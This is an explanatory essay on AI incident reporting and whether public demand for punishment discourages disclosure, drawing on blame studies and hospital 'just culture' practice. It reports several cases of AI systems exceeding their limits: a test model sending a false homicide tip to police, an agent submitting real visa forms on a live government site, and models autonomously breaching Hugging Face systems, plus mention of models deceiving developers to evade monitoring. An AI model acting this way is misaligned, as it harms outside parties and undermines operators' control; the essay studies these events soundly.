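# Public demand for punishment after AI harms and its effect on incident reporting

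## Incidents, reports and the question of blame

AI incident reporting means telling a regulator, another company, the people affected or the public that an AI system has done harm or come close to it. In July 2026, a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police then criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

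The police had reason to complain, but another company that saw the exchange might conclude that owning up brings trouble, and disclose less about its own incidents. When an AI system hurts someone, many people want somebody blamed and punished. Does this demand for punishment reduce what anyone learns about why AI systems fail?

The Philadelphia case doesn't settle whether fear of blame discourages reporting. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and fear of blame can't stop a company from reporting something it hasn't noticed, although it might explain why a company doesn't look very hard.

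### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. A hazard is an ongoing condition that makes either one possible.

Another of Anthropic's 2026 disclosures illustrates the difference between a hazard, a near miss and an incident. The company had assigned a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live website instead. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. The hazard was that a test agent could reach the live site, and the filings were a near miss. They would have been an incident if they had delayed a real applicant's case.

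Official definitions of an incident differ, so counts of "AI incidents" from different bodies are often not comparable. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the laws differ too. The EU's AI Act requires reporting only once harm has happened. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

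The newest official term is "control incident", which comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside. By that definition, the visa filings look like a full incident.

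The distinction matters for blame because the public usually gets angry only when there is a victim, and most safety events have none. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm; another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm events. Much of what can be learned therefore comes from events that give the public little reason for anger and that often only insiders know about. The dispute over punishment is about events that hurt somebody, since Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

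Both developers and deployers may have information about an AI incident. A developer builds the system, and a deployer puts it to use, as a hospital does when it buys a diagnostic model. One firm can be both, and most developers of general-purpose models also run the services people use. Where the roles are separate, each firm may see only part of a failure and can blame the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work.

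A self-report comes from the person or company whose own system or conduct played a part in the event. Other reports come from victims, journalists and researchers. In July 2026 two companies reported the same break-in, one as the victim and the other in a self-report. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its production systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

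Candor means promptly giving a full account of what went wrong to someone who can act on it. A company can report its own failure and still fall short of this by reporting late or leaving out the cause.

### Kinds of report

*Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes between mandatory and voluntary reports. Regulations require organizations to file mandatory reports, while individuals and groups may file voluntary ones, which guidelines often encourage. The explainer calls voluntary reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups "citizen reporting."

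Who learns the reporter's name is a separate choice. A public report, which Wei and Heim call "open", names the reporter. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the name but keeps it private. In an anonymous report, only the reporter knows it. Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs, but anonymous reports may be less reliable, and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. Most mandatory schemes for companies that Wei and Heim examined were open or confidential.

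Proposals differ on which incidents companies should have to report. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* favors mandatory reports only above a clear threshold, with near misses and early warnings shared voluntarily. It warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum members in its sharing pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would themselves have to report. The brief is therefore good evidence of what developers say they fear, but weaker evidence of how they would behave. Others, as Sidhu and colleagues note, want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, regardless of severity.

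### Three hand-offs

News of a failure usually has to pass from employee to employer, then from the company to a regulator or industry body, and then from either of these to victims and the public. Blame can stop it at any of these points. The order can vary. NIST, NSA and CISA list contacting affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices.

Automated monitors detect many of the incidents inside a company, but people reported 38.3% of them in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. A good deal therefore depends on whether engineers and operators speak up. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that a primary reason individuals stay silent is fear of being identified and then facing reprisals or a damaged reputation. This fear persists even in anonymous systems. When the law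 requires an organization to pass on reports with names attached, people also become warier of its internal reporting system. None of this evidence about fear comes from AI companies, though there is no obvious reason their staff would be immune.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had been unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems had anything to do with safety, and they answered the agency's requests in misleading and confusing language. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the issues NHTSA had identified. Wei and Heim use the episode to show the harm done by vague rules. But firms only benefit from a vague rule if they would rather not answer. These firms may have wanted to avoid blame, lawsuits or the cost of a recall, and the episode doesn't show which.

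The hand-off to victims and the public is the hardest to judge from outside. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, AI executives demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a round table, saying that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it was unclear whether it would withdraw the complaint. A full account would have had to state what failed, when OpenAI found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors want such facts.

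So OpenAI had an obvious legal reason to say little, and its investigation was also unfinished. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, and by July 29 the company was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is saying little because it fears a lawsuit or because it doesn't yet know what happened.

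### Four costs that go by the name of punishment

People who argue about "punishment" often mean different things by it. The word can refer to four consequences, which differ in who imposes them, who bears them, and whether lawmakers could promise to lift them for those who report incidents.

| Cost | Who imposes it | Who pays | Could a law lift it for those who report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
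| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors and courts | Individuals, the company, or both | Yes |
| Civil liability | Courts, when victims sue | Usually the company or its insurer | Yes, but at the victims' expense |
| Regulatory fines | Government agencies, sometimes through courts | Usually the company | Yes |
| Loss of reputation or employment | Customers, investors, employers, colleagues | Individuals, the company, or both | Dismissal in part, reputation hardly at all |

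Criminal prosecution depends largely on what people knew. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) write that the US Justice Department could apply existing fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes to an AI system's conduct by arguing that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed it. A frank internal memo could help prove or disprove that.

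Civil liability is the only one of the four whose money goes to the victim. If a legislature waives it, the victim loses compensation, whereas waiving fines reduces public revenue.

Some fines are concealment penalties, which punish hiding or misreporting separately from any punishment for the incident itself. The California law requires large AI developers to disclose how they assess certain catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a company for concealing known dangers in its products. Concealment penalties ought to produce more reports, so anyone who argues that punishment reduces reporting needs to specify which fines they mean.

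An individual engineer probably worries most about losing their reputation or job, and a promise not to fine their employer doesn't protect them from either. The Philadelphia police's criticism of Anthropic was also a harm of this kind.

### From harm to silence

The case that blame reduces learning rests on a chain of causes:

harm → public anger → official or market response → higher expected cost of disclosure → fewer reports

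Each link needs its own evidence, and any of them can fail. Harm spread thinly over many people may anger nobody. Anger may lead to no response, or to one that favors disclosure. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to repair the harm without delay. This demand for more reports raised the risk of staying silent at least as much as the risk of reporting.

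A company deciding whether to report has to weigh both of those costs. Suppose that disclosure costs it P, adding up all four kinds of cost. If it keeps quiet, the failure comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays P plus a concealment penalty H. A company that cares only about its own costs will report when

P < q(P + H), or equivalently H > P(1 − q)/q.

If the chance of discovery, q, is one in four, the concealment penalty, H, must exceed three times P for reporting to be the better choice. If the chance is four in five, H need only exceed a quarter of P. Raising P alone makes reporting less attractive unless discovery is certain, while raising H or q makes it more attractive. Real companies also care about trust and about warning others, so the sum shows only the direction of these effects. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had published its findings and gone to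 law enforcement by the time OpenAI spoke, so q was probably high. OpenAI's self-report is therefore weak evidence of what companies do about failures that only they know of.

Factors other than fear of the consequences could also explain why companies don't report AI incidents. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no broad US legal requirement that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Without a duty to report or an obvious place to send reports, companies might stay silent even if they had nothing to fear. Protecting those who report doesn't guarantee participation either. US railroads got a confidential close-call system modeled on a successful one in aviation, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

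The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of safety. Kesari (2023), discussed by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to their state's attorney general cut consumers' complaints about identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have been more careful because they knew they would have to report incidents. If so, some accountability prevents harm directly, and a full assessment would have to weigh that benefit against any reports it discourages.

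People who accept all this hold three main positions on what to do. The first is that punishment leads people to hide failures, so the rules should protect those who report honest mistakes. Safety specialists call this approach a just culture, and it still includes punishment for recklessness. The second is that accountability has to come first, because a company that faces no consequences has little reason to report a failure or fix it. The third is that apology and repair, meaning early admission, an explanation and compensation, can give victims much of what they want while keeping reports candid.

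Wei and Heim found that reporting systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a regulator that invites voluntary reports and then fines the people who send them will soon stop receiving any. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal.

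## What people want after an AI system causes harm

How much public anger hurts a company depends on whom people blame. They may blame the AI system, the person using it, the company behind it or even the victim. They may also want different things, such as money for the victim, a safer product or a culprit who suffers. A company can pay the victim and fix the product, but there may be no culprit to punish.

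### The retribution gap

The legal scholar John Danaher named this problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). A retribution gap opens when people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. Danaher had in mind machines with a lot of autonomy, such as self-driving cars, which can do many things without human input. A remotely piloted drone has no autonomy, so if it kills someone, there is a pilot to blame.

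The argument goes like this:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to punish that agent, or whoever is responsible for it, because they think the culprit deserves to suffer. Many philosophers think this attitude is correct.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the companies and programmers that made them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
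5. People will then be looking for a deserving culprit who doesn't exist, which is the retribution gap.

The evidence that people want retribution is fairly strong. Every known society punishes, and people in experiments will accept a loss to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. Danaher also relies on work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people match a punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they care about deterrence. Robots could cause more harm even if each one were safer than the person it replaced, because they would be doing so much more.

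The claim that nobody will deserve the blame is easier to dispute. Danaher argues that people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Robots probably lack the required beliefs and intentions. Their makers have some of the right mental states, but a system that learns may do things that none of them intended or expected. Because large teams build these systems, each person's share of the blame may also be tiny compared with the harm. Danaher accepts that some makers will deserve blame, and claims only that such people will become hard to find as systems become more autonomous.

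Whether a maker was reckless depends on what it knew. If engineers had warned that a test agent could reach live government websites, and managers had left it running anyway, there might be no gap. An honest incident report is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what the maker knew. Such a report can close the gap by showing who was at fault, so a company with something to hide has a good reason not to write one.

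Danaher separates the demand for punishment from the question of who pays. Courts can hold companies strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm without proof of fault, or governments can set up insurance funds. Either would get money to victims without identifying anyone who deserves to suffer. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers and chief executives punished.

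One proposal is for the law to hold a company's senior managers responsible for harm its robots cause, as it holds military commanders responsible for their troops' crimes. Managers would know the rule in advance and would have a reason to be careful. Danaher thinks this might work but sees several problems. In 1946 the US executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Many people think that was unjust. A rule this strict could also slow down useful technology, and it would be difficult to apply to a loose network of developers with nobody in charge.

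A believer in retribution might reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is getting away with anything, so there is no gap to worry about. Danaher concedes the point about desert and worries instead about what frustrated people will do. He makes three forecasts:

- **Scapegoating.** People may punish programmers and manufacturers more than they deserve. Companies may also steer blame toward the robot, perhaps by making it look more human.
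- **Distrust of the law.** If courts keep finding that nobody is to blame, people may lose respect for them, and some may take revenge themselves.
- **An opening for other kinds of justice.** When retribution keeps failing to find a target, people may become more willing to listen to those who would rather prevent harm than make somebody suffer for it.

Scapegoating matters most for incident reporting because it can help or hurt the company. A company that expects unfair blame will want to say little, while one that thinks it can blame the AI system may talk freely and misleadingly.

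### What the critics leave standing

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts most of Danaher's account of how people react but argues that the desire for retribution doesn't justify acting on it. He borrows an evolutionary argument from the philosopher Wiegman. Anger makes people feel that punishment is right whatever its results, but anger probably evolved because punishing people had useful results, such as deterring them from repeating the harm. If so, people would have this feeling whether or not punishment was good in itself, so the feeling is no evidence that it is.

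Kraaijeveld allows that retribution might have some other justification, so his "debunking" argument doesn't rule it out. The same reasoning also applies to anger at human criminals. People who accept the argument may stay just as angry. Kraaijeveld suggests that they train themselves by rehearsing the thought that retribution is the wrong response when a robot has done harm and they can't identify anyone to blame. He models this on methods for overcoming racial bias but doesn't test it. In any case, a company deciding whether to report an incident has to worry about unjustified anger as much as justified anger.

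Kraaijeveld's main example is from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans, slashed their tires and braked hard in front of them. Waymo is a different company, and its vans were a different model from the Uber car. As Kraaijeveld says, nobody can be certain that the attackers wanted retribution. If they did, the attacks were scapegoating, and Waymo could not have avoided them by being honest about its own accidents.

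In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany a story about a military pilot who bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The pilot was human in some versions and an AI system in others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how morally responsible they found the pilot and the general who had sent the aircraft.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Participants also held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average of the pilot's and general's ratings was therefore about the same whether the pilot was an AI or a human.

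This finding is a problem for philosophers who assumed people would find it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible. It also suggests that people who want a culprit may find one after all. But it doesn't refute Danaher, because his gap concerns who deserves blame, which a survey can't settle. If anything, the results support his view of human psychology, since people assigned just as much responsibility when a machine did the killing. However, Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, and someone can hold a machine responsible without wanting to punish it.

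### Who gets the blame

How much people blame an AI system depends heavily on whether the harmful idea came from the user. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 people in the UK and US that an AI had hacked into bank accounts and taken money. They varied what the user had asked for, and participants rated the blame from 0 to 100.

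| What the user asked for | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| To make money; the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither; the AI wanted power and chose hacking to get it | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the AI chose the means, participants blamed the user almost equally whether or not it had also chosen the goal. The user still got a blame score of about 50, even after asking for something innocent or for nothing of the kind. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done in the original story.

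A user can therefore gain from saying that the AI came up with the idea, but it is less clear that a developer can. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They then attributed less of the harm to the user, but no less to the AI. In Anthropic's account of its visa filings, a model chose the means itself, submitting a real form when the practice copy wouldn't load. That account may well be accurate, and these experiments give no strong reason to think that it spared the company blame.

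An AI system can't be a defendant, so a court has to place any blame for it on someone else. To study where people would place that blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four accidental harms involving generative AI. In one case, a couple fall for a fake kidnapping. The wife's TikTok videos had made it possible to clone a voice, and the husband didn't check whether the story was true. Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself.

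Thirty-six percent of these mock jurors blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is so wide that the experiment is better evidence that this shift occurs than of how common it is.

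Even a small shift can be expensive for the victim. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault. Under comparative negligence, the victim can still recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, an older and harsher rule, the victim gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues later taught some of the jurors rules with sharp cutoffs like this one, and gave them a calculator that showed who would end up paying. The jurors rarely moved their percentages across a cutoff. So anger at a machine could reduce what the company pays the victim.

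Researchers disagree about whether people blame machines less than humans. Among the driving studies that Nguyen and colleagues review, Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver both made a mistake, people blamed the automated one less, but Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) found that people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of a self-driving one, and that blame shifted to others as the human became less involved in the harm.

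Most of these studies ask people for opinions about invented stories, but *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For 76 of them the delegate was another person, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm that made about as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participants whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

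On average people paid a bonus even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller bonus. Decision-makers got about €0.85 when their own work failed and about €1.30 when they had delegated to an algorithm that failed. When the delegate was a person, the equivalent figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to escape punishment. I would not put much weight on this, because the result for algorithms only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and a significant difference in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Participants also didn't clearly take advantage of the effect, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be chance.

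The only party criminally charged over the Uber crash was Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the test car to take control if necessary. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term fits Vasquez only in part, since investigators found that she had been looking at a phone before the crash. But Uber had designed the test and chosen to rely on a human backup. Other test drivers who heard about the case had a reason not to report their own lapses, even if their employers had nothing to fear.

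### Whether punishing the machine helps

People who blame an AI system often want to punish it too, although they doubt this would achieve much. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents about an offense committed in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. Participants rated how much punishment the offender deserved on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the machines an average of 1.42 and the humans 2.41.

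Participants who read about a machine also rated what punishing it could accomplish, on a scale from −2 to 2. They didn't think punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75), but they did think the machine could learn from what it had done (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine. A second survey, this time of a demographically representative sample of 244 people, gave similar results.

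Participants who expected punishment to bring retribution or deterrence wanted more of it (correlations of 0.28 and 0.34), but those who thought that a machine could reform did not (−0.02). The data therefore don't support resolving the contradiction by assuming that people used "punish" to mean something like "correct," as when a programmer penalizes a model during training. Lima and colleagues also found that people wanted to punish the manufacturer and others connected with the machine, so punishing the machine was not a substitute for punishing the company.

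People may act on this urge even when they know it makes no sense. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognized that money means nothing to a computer.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues in reply to Danaher that punishing a machine could at least make people feel better. It cites an experiment in which people played a game judged by a robot called Robovie, which insisted that they had lost when they had won. Afterwards, 65% of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. The essay suggests that if designers can make robots that people regard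 as moral agents, punishing those robots may satisfy people's desire for retribution.

More recent experiments make this look doubtful. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), found that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them, but get less of a sense of justice from this than from punishing humans. Two follow-up experiments reproduced only some of the findings, so the size of the difference probably depends on the situation. Still, holding a robot accountable and feeling satisfied by its punishment seem to be different things. Danaher also worried that the companies with the most to gain from building robots to absorb blame would be those that deserved the blame themselves.

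Ungless and colleagues call the remaining problem a "satisfaction gap", in which the law responds to a harm but victims and the public are still unsatisfied. This gap can exist without Danaher's, and Danaher's without it. A court might convict an executive who fully deserved it and leave people unsatisfied because they wanted something done about the AI. Or a company might satisfy everyone by deleting a model, although no deserving culprit had suffered.

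Ungless and colleagues doubt that punishing the developer in the AI's place would be enough, citing the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that victims can't simply choose what will satisfy them. Their paper reviews other people's research and has no new data on this question. Eng and Yam's experiments don't settle it either, because they compared machines with humans who had done wrong themselves, not with developers punished for what their models did. Ungless and colleagues also mention evidence that a good attempt at repair can defuse the desire for punishment. If that holds for serious harms, companies could offer victims repair as well as someone to punish.

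### Payment, rules and retribution

Opinion polls on AI are easy to misread as evidence that people want retribution. Someone who says AI companies should be liable for harm may want to see a company suffer, which is retribution, but may instead want victims to be compensated or companies to be more careful. Support for government regulation is even weaker evidence, since a person can favor safety rules without being angry at anyone. To measure a wish for retribution, a poll would have to ask whether people still want punishment after the victim has been paid and the fault fixed.

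Some evidence suggests that people separate blame from payment. In another study by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A law that spared companies from fines when they reported incidents honestly, but still made them compensate victims, could satisfy people who wanted payment, though it would do much less to satisfy people who wanted retribution.

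Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, take a more favorable view of public blame. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but think investigators should treat complaints about it as clues. People who say they have no idea how a system works point to a lack of transparency, those who say it overruled them point to a lack of human control, and those who call it unethical point to a broken norm.

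Their main example is a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth, whose algorithm allegedly denied elderly patients care that their doctors had approved. The plaintiffs say the company knew that the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions. Patients' complaints could lead an investigator to look at how much power those reviewers had, but Killoran and Park haven't tested whether the type of complaint predicts the type of failure. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed different parties depending on a few details that varied between versions of the story, and in real incidents it is often the company that knows such details.

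Governments can respond to public anger with legal action, whether or not the public has the details right. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. A civil suit followed, and in September the state sought an injunction. Each measure meets a different public demand. A criminal investigation is meant to find a culprit, a civil suit can make a company pay, and an injunction can force it to change what it does. All three draw on the same facts, which a candid incident report would contain.

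## The case that punishment keeps failures hidden

People who expect a report to be used against them have a reason not to write it candidly. The best-known advocates of this view are James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error; David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who popularized just culture in American hospitals; and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has both promoted and criticized just culture.

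### Errors and the systems behind them

Reason distinguished two ways of explaining an accident. One, the person approach, is to blame whoever was closest to it for being careless or forgetful. The other, the system approach, is to find out what made the mistake likely and why nothing caught it. The system approach starts from the premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected", in Reason's words as quoted in *It is time to talk about people*.

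James Reason compared an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that every slice has holes that open and close, and that an accident happens when the holes line up. Anthropic's mistaken visa filings fit this model. The practice form failed to load, the agent could reach the real website, and apparently no check stopped the repeated filings. Firing the engineer who set up the test would not fix any of these three weaknesses.

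*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies safety research to AI and criticizes Reason's model for treating failures as random. A rushed launch can weaken several safeguards at once. This is another reason to look beyond the person who made the mistake, but doing so also leads to the managers who set the deadline, some of whom may deserve blame.

Reason also thought the person approach survives because blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, according to the summary of his work in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*. But investigators who take the act out of its context have trouble finding the conditions that will lead the next person to make the same error.

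### What punishment deters, and what it hides

*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives, gives the example of a doctor who means to prescribe 10 mg of a drug but writes 100 mg. Punishment can deter people who know they are taking a risk, but this doctor doesn't know, so the threat of punishment can do little to prevent the error.

Marx also quotes the opposing argument, from the notes to the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law. People who know that carelessness can lead to a conviction have an extra reason to take care. A doctor might reread a prescription, for example. The dispute is about whether the extra care is worth more than the reports that punishment discourages. Marx thinks it isn't, and points to large falls in accidents in aviation and industry. But he gives no figures, and the programs he has in mind also rewarded safe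 behavior, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from punishing less.

The physician Lucian Leape told Congress in the late 1990s that hospital reporting systems captured only 2% to 3% of major errors. Leape blamed punishment, and the American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* quotes his conclusion: "In a punitive system, no one learns from their mistakes". The figure shows that the systems missed nearly all major errors, but not how much of this was due to fear, since busy staff may also skip the paperwork.

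In another of Marx's examples, a hospital requires staff to label blood samples at the bedside. The bright lights are annoying a patient, so the worker who drew her blood turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she mistakes an unlabeled tube left by a nurse for one of her own. The patient later reacts badly to a transfusion of the wrong blood. If the hospital disciplines staff for breaking the rule, the worker may falsely say that she followed it and doesn't know what went wrong. The hospital then doesn't find out that its staff label tubes away from the bed.

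Such shortcuts are common. At one US airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved workers knowingly breaking company policy, mostly out of habits they didn't realize were dangerous. An AI engineer who routinely gives test agents more access than the rules allow would have the same reason to leave that out of a report.

Punishment doesn't always stop people from reporting, but it can make their reports less informative. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes a two-year study of an unnamed organization with 1,400 employees. At first, its operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder, a reprimand or retraining. Operators knew that colleagues would report them if they kept quiet, so they confessed readily and said as little as possible. One, whose quick confession closed the case for both operator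 and manager, admitted to not telling the truth and said the manager had encouraged this by assuming the wrong cause.

After about six months, the organization let operators bypass their managers and report confidentially to a safety team made up of other operators. The reports became more numerous and more detailed. Investigators had previously settled for explanations in which somebody should have been more careful, which Dekker and Laursen call "first stories". They now looked for "second stories", about the pressures and conflicting goals that had made the mistake seem reasonable at the time.

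The operators said they reported more mainly because they felt they could make a difference, not because they had stopped fearing punishment. This complicates the case against punishment. The organization also changed who received the reports and who asked the questions when it ended the reprimands, and Dekker and Laursen had no comparison group. An AI company that promised not to punish its engineers but ignored their reports might not see the same improvement.

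### Just culture, applied to a chatbot's mistake

Few people want to protect every kind of conduct. David Marx knew of no organization that let recklessness go unpunished, even among those that called themselves "blame-free". His 2001 guide used four overlapping categories of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violations. By 2007, in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he used three: human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness. Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, matches these three to redesign, coaching and discipline, respectively.

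Kroll and colleagues mention a situation that can illustrate this. A medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient, and a nurse whose job is to check its advice misses the mistake. The nurse gets the blame. Under a just culture, the hospital would first have to find out what the nurse knew and chose to do. The details in the last column are invented.

| Behavior | Meaning | Response | What the nurse might have done |
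| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | An unintended slip or lapse | Redesign the system | Checked the patient's medication list but confused two similar drug names |
| At-risk behavior | A shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | Skipped the list because the chatbot was usually right and the queue was long |
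| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious, unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Saw a warning, understood it and approved the drug anyway to finish early |

The substitution test helps distinguish a personal failing from a badly designed job. Envision Healthcare's *Establish a Just Culture to Improve Patient Safety* describes it as considering whether any equally trained employee would have done the same thing. If other nurses with the same queue would also have skipped the medication list, replacing this nurse won't protect the next patient. Many other nurses probably would have skipped it, because people who only monitor an automated system tend to become complacent, as Kroll and colleagues point out. The hospital could instead shorten the queue or have software check every recommendation against the list.

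Passing the test doesn't make the shortcut safe, since a whole ward can share a bad habit. It also doesn't clear everyone else. If a manager had seen the chatbot make this mistake in trials and switched off a safety check to launch on time, the manager may have been reckless. Just culture can therefore move blame up the hierarchy as well as reduce it. But the hospital may only find out what the manager did if the nurse admits to skipping the list.

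The response is supposed to depend on what the person chose to do, not on the result. A nurse who knowingly approved a dangerous drug should face discipline even if the patient was unharmed. Marx contrasts this with a scoring system that a Dallas hospital used for medication errors. A nurse got 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if the patient died, and more than 55 points could mean dismissal. A drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed could score under 20, while a sober, well-meaning nurse whose patient died could score over 80.

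Public anger, like the Dallas system, depends heavily on how bad the result was. Marx worried that after a big event the press and prosecutors would want someone to blame, and that hospitals would find it hard to resist them.

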